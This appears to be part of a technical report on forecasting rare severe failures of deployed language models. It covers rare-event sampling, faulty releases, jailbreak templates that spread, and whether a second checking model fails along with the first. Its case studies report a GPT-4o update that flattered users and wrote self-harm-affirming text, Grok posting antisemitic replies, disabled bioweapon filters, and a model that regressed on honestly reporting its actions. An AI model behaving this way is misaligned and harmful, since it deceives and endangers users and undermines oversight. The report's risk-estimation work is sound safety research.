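In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random prompts would lead a model to output a particular token (a word or part of a word) if it always chose the most likely one. They tested many tokens, with true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling over prompts was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal values, and both were better than ordinary sampling. However, the prompts were strings of independently chosen tokens, which are much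 simpler than real queries.

Another approach divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* uses a version called subset simulation. To estimate how often a model gives extremely long replies, the method starts with random prompts and keeps, for example, the 10% that produce the longest replies. It then creates variations of those prompts and again keeps the 10% that produce the longest replies. If 20% of the replies in the next round exceed the target length, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002. The method can work with as few as 200 model replies, but the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and the paper says its probabilities are not estimates for deployment.

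Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply a similar step-by-step method to a model's internal activity. In their tests on small models, this method did better in most cases when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

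They also note that importance sampling over prompts often finds no failures and returns an estimate of zero. A developer shouldn't apply the 3/N limit to such a result, because the altered sampling may have missed the failures that matter. If half of 500 samples come from the original distribution, only those 250 count towards N, so the limit is 3/250.

Methods that always take the most likely output can miss prompts that usually produce a refusal but sometimes produce harm. The results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that there may be many of these. Several other methods keep the prompt fixed and study the range of outputs:

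- Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, repeatedly cut a reply at a random point, generate a new ending, and accept or reject the change by a rule that favours rare outputs. They tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, by estimating how often its text is very hard to read.
- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but spend more of the budget on partial replies that seem likely to end in the rare event.
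- *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) approaches the rare event through intermediate levels. The ideal guide would be the chance that a partial reply will end in the event, but before the first word, this is the very probability that the method is trying to estimate. The paper therefore uses an approximate guide for the search and a separate definition of the event.

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues and by Schwarzer and Niekum account for both parts, because they compare elicitation probabilities across many prompts. None of these methods estimates θ for a stream of users. Many of their samples are variations of a few earlier ones, so any clumps among them come from the search. If the prompts match deployment, a developer can still estimate p with one of these methods and take θ from elsewhere. If p is 1 per million and θ is 1/3, the chance of at least one failure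 in 100,000 queries is 3.3%.

All these methods need some examples of failures or near-failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the risk from a model's internal structure, without finding an input that causes a failure. In its example, an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once. If each is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability is 1 in 10^40. That figure depends heavily on independence, because if one condition activated all 20 features together, the probability could be as high as 1 in 100. The organisation reports that its methods have not yet outperformed importance sampling.

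## When failures share a cause

A shared cause of failures, such as a faulty update, violates the clumping formula's assumption that distant parts of a log are nearly independent. Deployed language models are prone to shared causes because all users share the same model and safety filter, and often the same system prompt (standing instructions the developer adds to every conversation).

### Averaging over the clump rate

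Call any change to the model, its system prompt, its filter or its features a release. For a given release, let Λ be the expected number of clumps in the next n queries. If the developer knew Λ, the chance of no clump would be exp(-Λ). Before the release goes out, nobody knows whether it is faulty, so Λ is itself random. The chance of no clump is then the average of exp(-Λ) over the values Λ might take, each weighted by its probability:

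P(no clump) = E[exp(-Λ)], so P(at least one) = 1 - E[exp(-Λ)].

The number of clumps has a mixed Poisson distribution, which differs from the compound Poisson distribution in that the clump rate itself is random. In the simplest case, a release is faulty with probability q. If a sound release has λ_0 expected clumps and a faulty one has λ_1,

P(at least one) = (1 - q)(1 - exp(-λ_0)) + q(1 - exp(-λ_1)).

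Suppose a sound release averages 0.001 clumps in 10,000 queries, and 2% of releases have a fault that raises this to 5. A faulty release then has a 99.3% chance of at least one severe failure, and the chance for the next release is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 99.3% = 2.1%.

A log from a sound release puts the chance of at least one severe failure at 0.1%, however long the log is. A log of ten billion queries would contain about 1,000 clumps and give a 95% interval of roughly 0.094% to 0.106%. That interval is correct for the release that produced the log, but the chance for the next release is about 20 times higher.

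The clumping formula is still wrong when the log includes faulty releases. A very long log with the right share of them averages 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.101 clumps per 10,000 queries, which would give a 9.6% chance of at least one failure. This is too high because most of the clumps fall in a few faulty releases. The average of exp(-Λ) is never smaller than exp(-E[Λ]), so using the average rate can overstate the chance of at least one failure but never understate it.

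As in the earlier example of a faulty update, no single θ corrects this overstatement for every forecast period. The table shows how much the necessary θ changes with the period.

| Queries under one release | Estimate from a sound release | Estimate from the average rate | Correct chance | Factor that would correct the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.6% | 2.1% | 0.21 |
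| 100,000 | 1.0% | 64% | 3.0% | 0.03 |

The factor keeps shrinking because a fault that lasts as long as the release causes more failures the longer the release is used, while a burst of retries stays the same size.

Logs from many releases can reveal the problem. The variance of the number of clumps is E[Λ] + Var(Λ), where the first term grows in proportion to n and the second to n². With a fixed clump rate, the variance divided by the mean is about 1 for any n. In the example, this ratio is 5.9 for 10,000 queries and about 50 for 100,000. But the logs only help if at least one of the releases was faulty.

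### The number of releases is the sample size

Suppose a developer has put out 20 releases without a serious fault. The 95% upper limit on q, the chance that a release has a serious fault, solves (1 - q)^20 = 0.05, which gives 13.9%. The upper limit on the chance of a severe failure under the next release is therefore about 14%, even if each of the 20 releases handled a billion queries. If q is really 2%, there is a 67% chance that 20 releases would all be without a serious fault.

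Bringing the limit down to 2% would take 149 sound releases. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. At that pace, 149 releases would take about 30 years, and the early ones would by then be weak evidence about how new models are built. Averaging over plausible values of q gives 2.4% with the Jeffreys prior and 4.5% with a uniform prior, so with 20 releases the estimate depends largely on the prior.

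Counting every small change as a release makes the sample larger but mixes changes that aren't comparable. A hundred edits to the wording of a system prompt are poor evidence about the next change to the model's training. But small changes can't be ignored. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update of April 2025 to be fairly subtle, and afterwards concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch.

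### Faults that reached users

That update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the problem came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and completed it the next day. It changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the effect, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days. ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), though not all of them will have used it during those days.

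Most of the resulting flattery would not count as severe, but a few replies might. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the update, describes ChatGPT writing affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, at the request of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder. A grading rule that covers encouragement of self-harm would probably count these as a severe failure.

OpenAI's tests before the launch had generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, and more queries of the same kind would not have made up for that.

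The second case is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code that feeds into Grok, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, accidentally restored old instructions to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases without any prompting. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) describes several replies that repeated the same antisemitic phrase. These public posts would count as severe under any rule that covers hate speech.

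xAI also found that the instructions made Grok reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. Failures could therefore cluster within threads as well as within the 16 hours. A developer could still use the clumping formula for a period like this, with a failure rate and a θ specific to the fault, and then use the mixed formula to account for the chance that such a period occurs.

A fault that came to light in 2026 lasted much longer, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which summarises a risk report by Anthropic, says that a flag meant for internal use switched off the filters that block help with biological weapons on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's replies. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The flag also switched off logging of the traffic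 that the filters would have caught, and those logs might have exposed the fault.

It isn't clear whether any of these outputs would count as severe. Anthropic had a model check everything the contractors had written, and it marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clear misuse. But a severe failure is defined by the output, and a red-teamer can get a harmful output without misusing it. The case does show that a protection can be missing for 11 months without anyone noticing. Anthropic concluded that similar problems were more likely to exist than it had thought. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this the right thing to worry about and adds that such mistakes often last a long time.

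We can't estimate how common faults are from these three cases. They are well known because something went wrong, and there is no list of all the releases that caused no trouble.

### Attack templates that spread

An attack template can cause a single burst of failures at first and later become a shared cause. While only a few people in one chat group use a new jailbreak prompt, their failures form one clump, though perhaps a long one. Once anyone can find the prompt and it works on every account, it raises the failure rate across the whole service until the developer blocks it.

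How to treat a template depends on how long it works compared with the forecast period. Suppose new templates appear at random, one every 60 days on average. Each works for three days before the developer blocks it and causes at least one severe failure on each of those days. Over t days, the chance of at least one severe failure is 1 - exp(-(t + 3)/60). The 3 accounts for templates already in use when the period begins, which the clumping formula ignores. Including them raises the chance from 78% to 79% over 90 days, but from 1.7% to 6.4% over a single day.

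If each template worked for 180 days instead of three, at least one would be in use on 95% of days, so forecasting when the next template will appear would be fairly pointless. The developer should instead find out which templates work now and estimate the failure rate with those in circulation.

Imitation can spread a request quickly. SpaceDaily reports that around the end of 2025, Grok gained a feature that let people on X alter photographs of real people with short requests such as "put her in a bikini". On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. From that day to 8 January, Grok produced more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to a press article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026).

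The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 20,000 of Grok's images and classed 65% as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group estimated that about 23,000 images in all appeared to depict children, and these would count as severe failures under any reasonable rule. Failures on this scale required both the model's new ability and the surge in requests, so nobody could have predicted them from logs of the earlier model or of earlier requests. The problem then shrank about as fast as it had grown. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by mid-January, which suggests that xAI had added safeguards.

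Sometimes the response to a failure also affects every user. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) describes how two Anthropic models went offline worldwide on 12 June 2026, within hours of Amazon engineers reporting a jailbreak to the US government. They stayed offline for 19 days, and Claude Fable 5 returned with a new safety filter. Like any release, a new filter has its own chance of being faulty.

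### Whether a second model would fail too

A developer could have a second model check the outputs of the first. If each has an independent 2% chance of a serious fault, the chance that both are faulty is 0.04%. If the second is faulty in half of the cases where the first is, that chance is 1%, or 25 times as high.

Studies of ordinary mistakes suggest that different models often fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than would be expected if their failures were independent, and combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement expected from independent programs. The paper also cites evidence that errors become more correlated as models become more capable.

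Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether choosing dissimilar models helps. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and estimated how much structure two models' replies shared by measuring how much better a compression program did on them together than apart. Pairs that shared less were somewhat less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen to be dissimilar gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability, which is a useful gain but far smaller than independent failures would give.

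Some of the correlations in this literature are less informative than they look. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The outcome is the same for every model, so it makes the errors correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half of the events happened and two programs each forecast random numbers between 0 and 1, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out more generally that a claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes.

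None of these studies measured severe failures or faulty releases. A second model from another company should protect fairly well against a fault like Grok's stale instructions, because those came from xAI's own code. It probably protects less well against a weakness that both models learned from similar training data, or against a jailbreak that works on both. Using a model to check its own replies is worse still, since a fault may affect both the reply and the check.

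### Adding releases to the forecast

The first step is to estimate the clump rate separately for each release, which requires a log of every change that could affect the outputs, not just the model's name. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made Anthropic's coding tool perform worse, although the underlying model stayed the same. The changes reduced quality rather than causing severe failures, but the problems were hard to diagnose. Anthropic writes that each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and that its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems.

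When failures are rare, separate estimates for each release rest on little data. A log with four clumps may have one or none for each release. Separate estimates also describe only past releases.

A two-level model uses the variation between past releases to forecast the next one. Each release has its own clump rate, drawn from a common distribution, and clumps within a release follow a Poisson distribution with that rate. Suppose five releases handled 100,000 queries each and had 1, 0, 6, 2 and 1 clumps. The mean, m, is 2 and the variance is 5.5. If all five had the same rate, the variance should be about 2, and a spread this wide would occur only about 3% of the time. The excess, v = 3.5, is an estimate of Var(Λ). If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible choice for positive quantities, then

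P(at least one) = 1 - (1 + v/m)^(-m²/v).

For the next release's first 100,000 queries, this gives a 69% chance of at least one severe failure, compared with 86% from the average clump rate. For the first 10,000 queries, m is 0.2 and v is 0.035, and the estimates are 17% and 18%. The variation between releases matters little over so few queries. Five releases are too few to estimate v precisely.

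This formula has the same form as the averaged forecast for the developer's original log. In that forecast, the spread represented uncertainty about a single rate, and a longer log would reduce it. Here the spread represents real differences between releases, so it would remain even with a longer log from each release.

The two-level model can't account for a kind of fault that has never occurred. After 20 sound releases with similar clump rates, v would be close to zero and the forecast would go back to 0.1%. The developer therefore has to use judgement to include the possibility of a fault, using the formula with q, λ_0 and λ_1.

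It can help to split q into two parts, the share of candidate releases that have a serious fault and the share of those that testing catches. If one in ten candidates has a serious fault and testing catches 80% of those, then out of 1,000 candidates, 900 sound ones and 20 faulty ones would be released, so q would be about 2.2%. Companies do catch some faults in testing. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model had become worse at reporting honestly what it had done and at asking for permission (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*). A developer's records of rejected candidates are evidence about how many candidates have a serious fault. The share of faults that testing catches is harder to estimate, because some missed faults may never be discovered.

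The value of q matters more when the ordinary risk is low. For the developer's original log, with 0.2 expected clumps in the next 10,000 queries, a 2% chance of a fault raises the estimate only from 18% to 20%. With 0.001 expected clumps, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed q. It is 0.6% if q is 0.5%, 2.1% if q is 2% and 14% if q is 14%. A developer who reports a very low chance of failure should therefore state the assumed q next to it, because a more precise clump rate can't correct for a poor guess at q.

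Monitoring and rollback reduce λ_1 by shortening the time that a faulty release is in use. In the example, a faulty release has one clump per 2,000 queries on average. If the developer withdrew it after 500 queries, the chance of a severe failure before withdrawal would be 22% instead of 99%, and the overall chance for the 10,000 queries would fall from 2.1% to about 0.5%. A service with a million queries a day receives 500 queries in 43 seconds, so rollback will rarely prevent the first failure there, but it can greatly reduce the total number of failures. On such a service, the same fault would cause about 330 clumps in 16 hours, the time the Grok update was live, and about 170,000 in 11 months.

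To prevent the first failure, the developer has to find the fault before any output reaches a user. If the new release had this fault, replaying 10,000 logged queries through it would produce at least one severe failure 99.3% of the time. Detecting that failure requires a grader that recognises it, which OpenAI lacked for sycophancy. The replay must also use the live service's system prompt, filters and surrounding code. Sending queries straight to the model would have missed the stale instructions in Grok and the flag that switched off Anthropic's filters.
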